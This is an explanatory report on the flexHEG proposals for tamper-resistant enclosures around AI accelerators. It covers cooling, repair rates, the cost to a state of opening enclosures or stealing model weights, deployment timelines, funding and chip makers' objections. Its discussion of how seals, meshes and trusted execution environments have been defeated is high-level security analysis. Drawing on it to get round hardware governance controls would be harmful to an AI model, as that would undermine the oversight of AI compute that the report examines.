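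Confidential computing could also interfere with a retrofit. A Guarantee Processor in a spare PCIe slot would have to read the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's version of confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from doing so. Nvidia would need to change this restriction or build the processor's functions into its own system.

### Could a hardened chip do without an enclosure?

A chip designer might reasonably argue that a separate enclosure is unnecessary. If the keys, the meter and the licence check are all on the accelerator die, an attacker needs laboratory equipment to reach them. The designer could also spread thousands of small security circuits through the chip, each enabling an essential part only if it had recently received authorisation. An attacker might then have to alter many places on every chip. The data centre would avoid the false alarms, batteries and maintenance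 problems that come with a sensing enclosure.

This argument is strongest for smuggling. A smuggler who wants to train large models needs many working chips, and a method that takes days of skilled work per chip may not be worth the trouble. Petrie accepts similar reasoning for his firmware-only design, although he would still add tamper-evident packaging to future chips.

The chip's own defenses offer weaker protection when an attacker needs to compromise only one chip, as in the theft of model weights. Even a hardened chip depends on electricity from outside, so an owner who can reach the board can try voltage glitches for as long as necessary. The designer can add protection against known glitches, but an enclosure would keep most tools away from the board, so Petrie and Aarne would use both.

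Hardening a die does not protect accelerators already in use, and rival states may not trust a security system whose design is secret. Protections inside the chip are also more difficult to inspect. Inspectors can examine a seal in the data centre, but they might have to take a chip to a laboratory, and perhaps destroy it, to find a microscopic cut in one of its wires.

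## Can working accelerators be cooled and repaired inside one?

Cooling an accelerator inside a secure enclosure looks feasible, but the evidence so far is some design ideas and one rough calculation. Repair is harder because accelerators break down often, and a technician who opens an enclosure to replace one could tamper with everything else inside.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that cooling may be a particular challenge for tamper-resistant enclosures. Much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, and engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on AI training chips. Nvidia's B200 accelerator can give off about 50 times as much heat as IBM's 4770 security module.

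Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling. When they wrote in April 2025, most data centres still cooled their chips with fans, but some newer racks, such as Nvidia's NVL72, needed liquid. In these racks, coolant flows through a cold plate, a metal block that presses against the chip. Liquid cooling allows thinner trays, so more accelerators fit in a rack and the cables between them can be shorter, which makes the cables cheaper and reduces delay. An enclosure that made every tray much thicker would lose some of these benefits.

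### A wall between the chip and the cold plate

The wall could go between the chip and the cold plate, which would leave all the plumbing outside. The heat would then have to pass through the wall itself. In a footnote to the interim report, Petrie and colleagues estimate how much hotter this would make a chip that gives off 700 watts through a die of 820 square millimetres. They assume a copper wall 2 centimetres thick:

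temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (area × conductivity)

700 × 0.02 ÷ (0.00082 × 401) = 42.6°C

The footnote rounds this down to 42°C. If the outer face of the copper stayed at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C.

The estimate assumes that heat flows straight through the copper and that the temperature doesn't drop at the joints. In a real plate, some heat would spread sideways, which would reduce the temperature difference, but the joints between the chip, the wall and the cold plate would each increase it. The outer face would also probably be warmer than 20°C, because the coolant has to be colder than the surface it cools. If the outer face were at 40°C, the same chip would reach 82°C.

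A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Its temperature would depend on the area through which the heat leaves, so the table shows results for one 820-square-millimetre die and for two side by side.

| Heat and area | Difference across 2 cm of copper | Difference across 2 mm of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W through 820 mm² | 42°C | 4°C |
| 1,200 W through 820 mm² | 73°C | 7°C |
| 1,200 W through 1,640 mm² | 36°C | 4°C |

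A copper wall 2 millimetres thick would therefore do little harm, even with the hotter chip. But plain copper cannot detect a drill. If the enclosure has to react to an intrusion, the wall needs a sensor, such as a wire mesh, electrically insulated from the copper. Ordinary plastics conduct heat roughly 1,000 times less well than copper, so a plastic film 0.02 millimetres thick would raise the chip's temperature about as much as the 2 centimetres of copper. A film of 0.1 millimetres would make the 700-watt chip more than 200°C hotter.

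Some ceramics insulate against electricity but conduct heat well, so this problem may be solvable. But the interim report's calculation covers only the copper, and the insulation could matter much more.

A tamper-evident enclosure would avoid most of this difficulty. A plain metal wall with seals along its edges needs no insulating layer, and an inspector could remove the cold plate to look for holes.

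### Pipes, closed loops and foam

The wall could instead go around both the chip and its cold plate. The cold plate would then touch the chip as it does now, and the coolant would carry the heat out through pipes in the wall. If the coolant is water and warms by 10°C, removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres a minute, which a narrow pipe can carry.

Each pipe is also a hole in the enclosure. Someone could turn off the coolant, disconnect the pipe and push a probe through the opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the opening with a defensive layer that lets liquid through. They do not say what the layer would be made of, and engineers would have to make sure it did not clog.

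With a closed loop, the enclosure would need no opening for coolant. The coolant would circulate inside and pass its heat to a second stream of liquid outside through a heat exchanger in the wall, where a thin metal barrier would keep the two streams apart. The exchanger takes up space and makes the chip somewhat hotter, because heat moves between the streams only if the inner one is warmer. The loop also needs a pump. If the loop leaked, or a pump inside the enclosure failed, the operator would have to open the enclosure or stop using the accelerators in it.

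Air cooling needs much larger openings. Removing 1,200 watts with air that warms by 10°C takes about 100 litres of air a second. Petrie and colleagues propose using the metal-coated foam mentioned earlier, compressed so that no tool has a straight path through it, and forcing air through it at high pressure. The fans would use more power than they do now. Dust would also collect in the foam, which would restrict the airflow and might change the pattern that the radio sensor is meant to check.

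None of these designs has published results from a working accelerator. The interim report concludes that engineers can probably adapt existing enclosures to the heat, but that specific designs still need thermal calculations. The 2025 technical paper describes much the same options without supplying those calculations. The published tests of the radio sensor's prototype covered detection but not cooling.

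*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends testing existing protections at the power levels of AI chips. This would probably be difficult without the chip designers' help, according to the paper, which suggests starting with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. Such tests could show whether the sensors work near a fast chip, but they would be less useful for assessing cooling unless the test chip produced as much heat as an accelerator.

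Cooling is generally easier in a larger enclosure. A wall around a whole rack is far enough from the chips that the existing cold plates and internal pipes don't have to change. One pair of large pipes could cross the wall, instead of a pair for each of 72 accelerators, and a single heat exchanger could serve the whole rack. However, a larger enclosure is worse for repairs.

### How often would someone have to open it?

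The best failure figures in the flexHEG papers come from the Llama 3 run mentioned earlier, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne add that Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Even if all 466 were unexpected, hardware would account for about 363 of them. Over a full year, that comes to:

363 ÷ 16,000 × 365 ÷ 54 = 0.15 hardware interruptions per accelerator

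So in a group of 13 accelerators, hardware would interrupt the work about twice a year.

Many of these interruptions would not require opening an enclosure, because sometimes a restart is enough and sometimes the fault is in a cable or switch outside. But the figure leaves out broken parts that did not stop the run. It also describes one company's H100s in 2024, and newer accelerators may be more or less reliable. Petrie and Aarne list the maintenance needs of AI accelerators, and how far operators could realistically reduce them, as questions for further research.

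The next table therefore shows the chance that an enclosure needs at least one internal repair in a year under three assumptions. The chance is 1 − e^(−rn), where r is the yearly number of repairs per accelerator and n is the number of accelerators in the enclosure. This treats failures as independent and equally likely throughout the year.

| Share of hardware interruptions that need a repair inside | 1 accelerator | 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators |
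|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 71% | More than 99.9% |
| One in four | 4% | 26% | 94% |
| One in ten | 2% | 12% | 67% |

Even under the mildest assumption, two out of three racks would need a repair every year. If every hardware interruption required a repair, the average rack would need 11 a year.

Larger enclosures do not change the total number of repairs much, but they expose more accelerators to technicians in each repair. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and one hardware interruption in ten needs an internal repair, it would make about 1,500 repairs a year. With one accelerator per enclosure, those repairs would expose about 1,500 accelerators, all of them faulty. With 72 per enclosure, they would expose accelerators about 110,000 times, an average of more than once a year for each accelerator, and almost all of the exposed accelerators would be working.

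The need for repairs is a serious weakness in a large enclosure that relies on seals. If technicians routinely break the seal, a broken seal no longer shows that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to rely instead on repair records, which the owner's staff would normally write.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has a different problem, because it responds the same way whether a technician or an intruder opens it. If opening it disables its contents, an operator who needs to replace one failed part in a rack could lose 72 accelerators. The designers could add a way to switch off the response for authorised repairs, but anyone who learned to use it without permission could open the enclosure without disabling the contents. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody be able to open an enclosure after it has been closed, for security reasons.

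### Leaving the broken parts inside

An operator could avoid opening a large enclosure for repairs by including spare accelerators. When an accelerator failed, the software would stop using it and move its work to a spare. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out.

How well a spare can replace a failed accelerator depends on how the accelerators are connected. In an NVL72, each accelerator reaches all the others through central switches. If one fails, the rest can still communicate, and a spare on the same switches can take its place. Google connects its accelerators, called TPUs, in a grid, where they pass on data for one another. A failed TPU therefore blocks some of the routes between the others, and a spare at the edge of the grid does not fill a gap in the middle. Petrie and Aarne expect a single failure to cause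 significant routing problems in such a network.

The number of spares depends on how long the enclosure has to stay closed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that an AI accelerator stays in use for about three years. If one in ten of the Llama 3 hardware interruptions meant a dead accelerator, a rack with 72 in use would lose three or four over that time. It would need six spares to have about a 95% chance of never running out. Those spares would add about 8% to the cost of the accelerators, more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne would tolerate for a system required by regulation.

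It would be cheaper to let the rack gradually lose capacity. If the operator used all 72 accelerators from the start and did not replace those that failed, the rack would be missing fewer than two on average over the three years, or about 2% of its capacity. The software would have to handle a changing number of accelerators, which is harder for training jobs that divide a model into equal parts.

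Neither method would work at the highest failure rate in the table. If every hardware interruption permanently disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose about 27 of its 72 in three years. A sealed rack is therefore plausible only if permanent failures are much rarer than interruptions, and the Llama 3 figures are not enough to establish that they are.

Spare accelerators also do not protect against failures in the parts that all the accelerators share. An NVL72 has nine switches for its fast internal connections, along with main processors and network cards. A closed cooling loop would add at least one pump. Designers would need to duplicate these parts too, or accept that one failure might put the whole rack out of service.

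In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues apply the same idea to a data centre in a shipping container. Inspectors from both sides of an agreement would check the hardware in a shared facility, and the owner would then take the sealed container to a location it did not have to disclose. A military that would refuse to admit inspectors to a base might accept this arrangement. But each repair would require returning the container to the facility for another inspection. Harack and colleagues would therefore plan for some failures, either by adding extra capacity or by letting performance decline gradually. They describe the proposal as highly speculative.

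### Repairs under supervision

If the enclosure has to be opened, someone the other side trusts could watch. Harack and colleagues consider groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, and say that replacing a failed part would put verification at risk unless an inspector oversaw the work. They expect a data centre to need inspectors intensively when it first joins an agreement and only occasionally afterwards, for example when failed hardware is replaced.

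In a supervised repair, the inspector might first check the seal and compare the accelerators' identities with a register. The technician would replace only the faulty part. The inspector would then examine the new part, watch the technician close the enclosure and attach a new seal. Cameras could record the visit.

The inspectors' workload would probably be manageable. At one hour per repair, the 1,500 repairs in the earlier example would take one person about a year. If every hardware interruption required a repair, the total would be 15,000, enough to occupy about nine people for a year. Travel would add to this, and a treaty might require inspectors from several countries at each visit.

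Waiting for inspectors could cost more than their wages. If a whole rack stood idle for a day before each repair, it would lose about 0.3% of its yearly capacity at the lower failure rate and 3% at the higher one. The 3% loss exceeds the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in typical cases. The operator could reduce the loss by running the rack without the failed accelerator until the inspector arrived. Harack and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hardware might be able to prove that a dead chip was switched off, which would make it safer to save several repairs for one visit.

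These are calculations, and nobody has yet published a trial. Harack and colleagues call for more research into how much efficiency would be lost by having inspectors present whenever someone works on the chips.

### Replacing the enclosure instead of opening it

If each enclosure held one accelerator, as Petrie and colleagues preferred in the interim report, the technician could swap the whole enclosure without opening it. The failed unit could then go to a trusted facility for destruction or supervised repair, so supervision may be unnecessary at the data centre.

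Newer servers make this harder than it was in 2024. Each tray in an NVL72 holds two units, each of which combines two accelerators and a main processor. An enclosure around a single accelerator would have to fit, along with the cold plate, onto crowded hardware shared with other chips. Designing one might require the manufacturer's help.

Enclosing each tray may be a better compromise. A tray holds four accelerators, so on the milder assumption about 6% of trays would need an internal repair each year. Technicians could disconnect the coolant and cables, slide out the sealed tray and replace it with a spare, while the other 68 accelerators in the rack stayed sealed. The data centre would lose little working time because repairs could wait until the tray reached a workshop with an inspector. The operator would need a stock of spare trays, and the fast connections between trays would still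 need encryption.

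## Would an enclosure hold against a determined state?

In April 2025, flexHEG designers Petrie and Aarne wrote that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures. They found it difficult to estimate the cost of each break-in, which affects how many enclosures a state could open. A state may open only a few if each costs a million dollars to break into, but it can open them all if each costs a thousand.

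Petrie and colleagues had called this unclear in the interim report eight months earlier. Their open research questions included how secure the best existing enclosures are and how anyone could demonstrate the security of a finished flexHEG.

The change does not seem to come from a new attack. Both reports say that, judging by the public literature, the best enclosures are very difficult to get around. In a single discussion, Petrie and Aarne first call it unclear how well certified devices would withstand state-backed attackers, then conclude that states can likely defeat the best enclosures. "Likely" is therefore best read as a guess about what states can do in secret.

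It is reasonable to guess that an enclosure would not hold against a determined state. The state can buy many copies to practise on, and the enclosure may stay in service for years while the state's tools improve.

### The record of certified devices

Nobody has publicly broken any of the four FIPS 140 level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne counted. That is mildly encouraging, but a state that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret. Better evidence comes from Anderson and his students, a skilled group who spent five years on IBM's 4758 and tried but failed to break its hardware. But they worked at a university, with far fewer people and less equipment than a national laboratory.

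In a footnote, Petrie and Aarne add that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. They cite *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, so this is the same model whose hardware Anderson's group had failed to break. The attackers used the kind of weakness that Anderson and Bond had found in its commands, and the housing stayed intact.

The case therefore offers little evidence about enclosures, but it is a warning for flexHEG. A bank's module accepts a fairly short list of commands, whereas a Guarantee Processor would have to accept new rules, firmware updates, licences and messages from thousands of other devices. A state would probably look for a mistake in how the processor handles these inputs before trying to cut through the enclosure.

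Skorobogatov's 2018 attack on a chip protected by wires in epoxy is still the best public evidence that such protection can be physically defeated. Newer enclosures may do better, but his attack shows what one skilled researcher could achieve, and a state could employ hundreds of them.

An accelerator's enclosure might also be weaker than the certified ones. A GPU produces more heat than a bank module, and Petrie and colleagues point out that its connections to other chips may be more extensive or more delicate. Each cable through the enclosure wall needs a gap that designers have to protect. Until someone builds and tests such an enclosure, the most anyone can hope is probably that the first versions will match the record of the small bank modules.

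### The record of seals and trusted execution environments

Petrie and Aarne cite a paper by R. G. Johnston and colleagues, *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, as evidence that people can defeat some Cold War seals. If an intruder opens a seal and restores it perfectly, an inspector will record a compromised machine as intact. If a mesh fails to detect a drill, the drill may at least leave a hole for someone to find later.

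Petrie and Aarne's reply, that this would be hard to do unnoticed on a large scale, is more convincing for small enclosures than for large ones. Suppose a technician needs an hour to open and restore one seal. Getting at 2,048 accelerators, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, would take about a year of working days if each accelerator had its own seal. With one seal for each rack of 72, it would take 29 hours, and security would depend mostly on the cameras and guards.

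The trusted execution environment (TEE) has a much worse public record. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's version, SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some of these exploited side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or power use, and others deliberately caused errors in the processor. Petrie and Aarne add that researchers sometimes find serious TEE flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

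It would be unfair to count these as failures of physical protection because, as Ansari notes, the makers of such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. He also quotes the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. An enclosure would add some of that protection but would not stop a software attack.

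The TEE record suggests another reason to be cautious about the certified modules. Intel sold SGX in ordinary processors, so researchers could easily buy one to study, and they kept finding flaws. Very few people have level 4 modules to experiment on, so the modules' clean record may partly reflect how few people have tried to break them.

### Can a secure design also be open?

The makers of the certified modules publish little about how their tamper protection works. Petrie and Aarne think this is because the hardware security industry commonly relies on secrecy. They also think hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does. Cryptographers can publish a good cipher because an attacker who knows how it works still has to find the key, but an attacker who knows where an enclosure's sensors are can plan a route around them.

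Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether an unbroken enclosure has an excellent design or has attracted little attention. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours that the American government has private projects with even more advanced defences. If these exist, the public record may understate the abilities of defenders as well as attackers.

In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues promise a fully open-source FlexHEG design that outsiders can audit and that can also withstand tampering by states. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept a secret design, because it could conceal a way for its maker to spy on or disable their accelerators. Yet Petrie and colleagues also suggest that it may be useful to obscure the system that collects information from the accelerator. That would make the design harder to audit, and the report does not settle how much the designers could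 hide before auditors lost confidence.

Keeping the design secret would not help much under a treaty, because the main attackers are the states that helped design the enclosure, and they would have the drawings. The designers therefore have to assume that the attacker knows everything about the design except what varies randomly from one device to the next. This favours the mesh-based physically unclonable function (PUF), because the drawings would not reveal the key of any particular device.

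Openness also lets more people look for flaws before the enclosures go into use. Petrie and Aarne cite "Security through transparency", Raspberry Pi's report on a public hacking challenge for its RP2350 chip. They also cite an independent account of a laser attack on the same chip "on a budget", so at least some laser attacks don't require a state's resources.

A public challenge is a good way to find weaknesses that a company or university could exploit. It is a weaker test of whether an enclosure would hold against a state, because a government with a working attack would gain more by keeping it secret for later use than by claiming a prize.

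### What do other researchers think?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats robust protection against tampering, potentially by states, as an open challenge. This judgement carries some weight because Vincent Immler, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote a 2018 review of physical security enclosures that both flexHEG reports cite. But Petrie and Kulp are co-authors too, so the paper is not an independent assessment of their proposals.

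Ansari, who writes from outside this group, places flexHEG's verification functions among the mechanisms that still need research and development, a category he defines as plausible technology with no working prototype. He sees an advantage in enclosures over designs that scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip. Each of those circuits would need its own defences against glitches and leaks, and he doubts that the proposed circuits have room for them. An enclosure lets designers concentrate their effort on one boundary, but it also creates a single point of failure.

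He also collects doubts from earlier work. Sastry and colleagues called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven", and Kulp and colleagues wanted more research on keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession. Both groups accept that some form of hardware governance could be useful, but they have doubts about relying on it against an owner who has the chip and plenty of time.

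### Does it have to be unbreakable?

No enclosure is likely to meet the flexHEG memo's original standard against a state. Petrie and Aarne use a more modest test, under which an enclosure is secure enough if, for most attackers in most circumstances, breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. They would combine the enclosure with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

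They offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that it did not achieve perfect verification between the United States and the Soviet Union, but that surprise inspections made cheating harder. But the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. British and American experts visited some Soviet sites in 1991, when the programme had already been running for well over a decade.

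Ansari's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is better because the agency does carry out inspections. He recommends using tamper evidence against states, modeled on those inspections. Inspectors could find signs of an attack in the enclosure, in a chip they cut open, or in a register that does not match the machines in the building.

Besides seals, nuclear inspectors use material accounting, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, according to Ansari. Some of these methods would work less well for accelerators. Accounting can reveal that a state has diverted uranium because the uranium is missing from where it should be, but a compromised accelerator can stay in its rack and appear in every count, and stealing a signing key leaves nothing missing. Inspectors of accelerators would therefore depend more on examining each enclosure closely.

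Ansari considers ordinary on-site inspection possible today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. But he reports that Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and do not think the highest is feasible yet. That level includes short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample hardware, which are among the methods most likely to catch a skilled state.

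### What would it cost to free the accelerators?

A simple model can test the argument that an enclosure only has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a state has left a treaty and wants to free its accelerators from the rules they enforce. It pays once to develop an attack and then pays again for every enclosure it opens:

total cost = research cost + cost per enclosure × number of enclosures

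The attack is worthwhile if the research and the opening of enclosures cost less in total than the freed accelerators are worth to the state. Suppose the research costs $50 million, opening each enclosure costs $60,000, and each freed accelerator is worth $40,000. Nobody has published estimates of these costs for a real accelerator enclosure, so only the pattern of the results matters.

| Accelerators freed | Value to the state | Cost with 1 per enclosure | Cost with 72 per enclosure |
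|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 million | $110 million | $51 million |
| 10,000 | $400 million | $650 million | $58 million |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | $6.05 billion | $133 million |

If each enclosure holds one accelerator, the attack never pays, because opening an enclosure costs the state more than it gains. If each holds 72, opening one costs only about $830 per accelerator, and the state recovers its research cost after freeing about 1,300 accelerators, or 18 racks.

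This comparison assumes that a rack costs no more to open than a single enclosure. A rack could have thicker walls and more sensors, but opening it would have to cost more than $2.88 million, 48 times the figure in the example, to give the same protection.

Small enclosures provide this protection only while each one is expensive to open. If practice and better tools reduced the cost from $60,000 to $10,000, the attack on single enclosures would be profitable for any state that wanted to free more than about 1,700 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne say this cost is hard to estimate. The reply that cheating need only be unprofitable therefore depends on a number that perhaps only a few governments know.

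The research cost matters much less to a state with many accelerators. Raising it tenfold, to $500 million, would add only $4,500 per accelerator if the state freed 100,000. Designers who want to stop a large state should therefore try to make opening each enclosure slow and hard to automate, even for an attacker who knows how. This also makes an open design easier to accept, since secrecy mainly raises the research cost, which a large state can spread across all its accelerators.

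### What if some attempts fail?

In the model so far, every attempt works. A tamper response makes failures expensive. Suppose each attempt to open an enclosure costs $10,000 and works half the time. When it fails, the response destroys an accelerator that would still have been worth $20,000 to the state under the rules. An average attempt then gains $20,000, which is half of the $40,000 gained from a success, and costs $20,000, which is $10,000 for the work plus an average of $10,000 in destroyed hardware. The average attempt breaks even, so the state cannot recover any of its research cost.

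A tamper response that a state can beat half the time may still be worth having, because failed attempts are destructive. Seals don't provide this protection once the state has left the treaty, because a failed attempt to bypass them destroys nothing.

While the state remains in the treaty, seals can also make an attack harder and riskier. The state has to restore each enclosure well enough to pass an inspection, which may take much more skill than cutting it open, and it faces penalties if it is caught. An enclosure can therefore be easy to defeat openly even if it is hard to defeat in secret.

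### How much is a freed accelerator worth?

A company can estimate the value of a freed accelerator fairly easily by comparing the gain with the price of renting or buying more hardware. A state that believes it is racing a rival for a decisive military advantage may value the accelerators at many times their price. If each were worth $400,000 to that state, the original attack on single enclosures, at $60,000 per opening, would pay for itself after about 150 accelerators.

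A state would not spend more to free an enclosed accelerator than it would spend on an unrestricted one from a smuggler or its own factories. But if export controls and inspections have closed off those sources, that limit disappears and the enclosed accelerators become more valuable, which would give the state more reason to attack the enclosures.

The cost argument is therefore fairly strong against companies, smugglers and states with only a modest interest in cheating, but an enclosure can at most delay a state that would pay almost anything.

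### When one opened device is enough

The cost model gives a different result if the state wants to steal a rival's AI model, because it may then need to open only one enclosure, at a total cost of $50.06 million. Almost all of this is research, so making each enclosure more expensive to open or putting fewer accelerators in each one would make little difference. The theft is worthwhile if the AI model is worth more than about $50 million to the state.

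Petrie and colleagues recognised this difference in the interim report. They wrote that for some threats it is enough to make extracting data from each device expensive, while for others it would help to prevent even one extraction. Secrecy is more useful in the second case than in the case of 100,000 accelerators, because the thief cannot spread the research cost over many devices.

If the method leaks, or the state shares it with an ally, the next thief avoids the research cost and pays little more than the $60,000 it costs to open an enclosure. Owners would then have to replace or strengthen every enclosure of that design, or keep valuable models off the accelerators inside.

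A large model may not fit on one accelerator. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, according to Petrie and Aarne, and at one byte each they need 671 gigabytes, more than a single Nvidia B200 can hold. A thief who opened one single-accelerator enclosure might get only part of the model, unless the keys inside also decrypted the rest. A rack of 72 accelerators would probably hold the whole model. But having to open four enclosures instead of one would add only $180,000 to the $50 million already spent on research.

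## How soon could enclosures be in use, and what stands in the way?

A tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators could be in use before 2030 if serious work starts soon. Protection built into new accelerators would probably not become standard until the 2030s. Both depend on chip makers and data centre operators, and there is little public evidence that either group has started.

### What the estimates measure

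In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of dedicated work to make their hardware secure enough for its plan. That period begins whenever the firms start, and it excludes the time needed to get the improved chips into data centres. Ansari, citing the same report, allows another four years for that, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a team could have a tamper-evident enclosure ready to deploy within one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. Four people could do that much work in six months to two and a half years. They assumed the team would adapt existing methods, such as seals and cameras. Better protection would take longer.

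The enclosure is a small part of the flexHEG programme. The estimates for the programme's four projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, most of them for the Guarantee Processor and for software that records and checks what the accelerators did. Petrie and Aarne envisioned an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million. If the parts were easy to integrate with current hardware, the full system could be in use within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait until accelerator designers included it in new products.

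For protection built into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne add the time needed to change the designs to the time needed to displace older chips:

Shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

Longest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The 1 to 4 years is their rough estimate for changing all the leading designs. The 2.7 to 3.9 years comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. This is how long an old generation stays useful for frontier development after a new one launches. The old accelerators would still work after that, and their owners could use them for smaller jobs. If growth in computing power slowed, displacing them would take longer.

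The table shows what each estimate would mean if the work began in December 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | A tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres | 1–3 years | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security from leading chip firms | 18 months–4 years | Mid-2028 to late 2030 |
| Petrie and Aarne | A full flexHEG system, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
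| Petrie and Aarne | Built-in protection that has displaced older chips at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |
| Ansari, citing CNAS | Adequate security, then widespread deployment | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |

The last two rows end at almost the same date, but they are not independent, because Aarne worked on both of the underlying reports.

Petrie and Aarne also set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and the AI systems of the early 2030s might run on the same hardware. By their own figures, built-in protection could not have met this goal, because a manufacturer that started the day they published would have needed until about the end of 2028. Only a retrofit or a firmware update could have been ready in time.

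### What has anyone built?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, anticipated faster progress, saying that a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven product. Its goal was for every component to reach at least 7, which usually means a prototype working in its real environment.

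Ansari's April 2026 rating of flexHEG's verification functions corresponds to level 2 or 3. He chose the lower rating when sources disagreed and relied on published work, so a private prototype would not have changed his assessment. Still, his rating is far below level 7.

This work has received some funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, about two-thirds of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The recommendations include $1.2 million for the company Amodo Design, $1.3 million for two projects at another company, Earendil, about $1 million in total for several American universities, and $461,000 for TamperSec, a start-up that makes enclosures for AI hardware. Longterm Wiki, which copies the fund's records, lists another $500,000 from Tallinn for flexHEG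 prototypes at a company called Saturn Data.

Together these grants total less than half of $10 million, the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range. They could still have paid for the tamper-evident enclosure by itself, since even ten person-years at $250,000 each would cost only $2.5 million. But most recipients received general support, so the amounts do not show how much anyone spent on enclosures.

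The recipients have published little about their results. In a hiring notice on the web forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that TamperSec's product prevents changes as small as a few nanometres to a chip, but gives no test results. A team listed in PL Network, an online directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The listing does not describe what the prototypes withstood.

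The most detailed public tests involve destroying the chip with small explosives. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) summarises a conference talk on this work, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported. In three of the eight tests, the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The speaker's claim that the approach is suitable for immediate deployment is too optimistic, because the summary also lists unsolved problems with permits, transport and safe containment, and leaves the connection to tamper sensors for future work.

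As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete enclosure around a working accelerator, or the results of outside specialists trying to break one. Companies may have private results, but a buyer or treaty partner cannot rely on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

Judging by the public record, the memo's forecast for 2025 was too optimistic. But the designers made it conditional on a consolidated effort, and less than $5 million spread across about nine recipients hardly counts as one. It is too early to judge Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a tamper-evident enclosure, because three years from their report is April 2028.

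Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia is now selling Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the Blackwell chips that Petrie and Aarne used as their example. An enclosure fitted closely to a Blackwell board might need to be redesigned for Vera Rubin chips.

### Why chip makers matter

A manufacturer controls most of the information an enclosure designer needs, including the board layout, how heat leaves the chip and which connections must cross the enclosure wall. It also holds the keys that sign firmware, so outsiders cannot connect a tamper sensor to the accelerator's security functions without the manufacturer's help. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* says that security circuits inside the chip would likewise need substantial work from the leading accelerator designers.

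A retrofit needs less help from the manufacturer but more from the data centre. Petrie and Aarne expect that putting a modified component into major data centres would take substantial cooperation from whoever normally manages that component. The largest cloud companies, for example, already have their own network security hardware, which would be costly to replace. A plain seal on a rack requires much less of them, apart from letting inspectors in.

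CNAS proposes to persuade manufacturers with "advance export market commitments". The government would promise a company access to certain foreign markets if the company first built an agreed set of security features. For example, the government might relax its policy of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS borrowed the idea from vaccine policy, where governments have promised to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The public would pay nothing, because the companies' reward would be sales that export controls now prevent.

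This reward has become harder to offer. Eastland reports that a bill moving through Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. A company shut out of a large market has more to gain from getting back in, so the incentive could be powerful, but only if Congress were willing to trade access for security features, which it is not currently offering to do.

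### Kill switches and back doors

Nvidia has publicly opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a permanent control in the hardware would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone.

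CNAS had replied to part of this objection in advance by explaining that its mechanisms would check what an owner reported about a chip's use, without secretly monitoring anyone. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) likewise presented the design as a set of security requirements that rule out covert surveillance and preserve the owner's trust.

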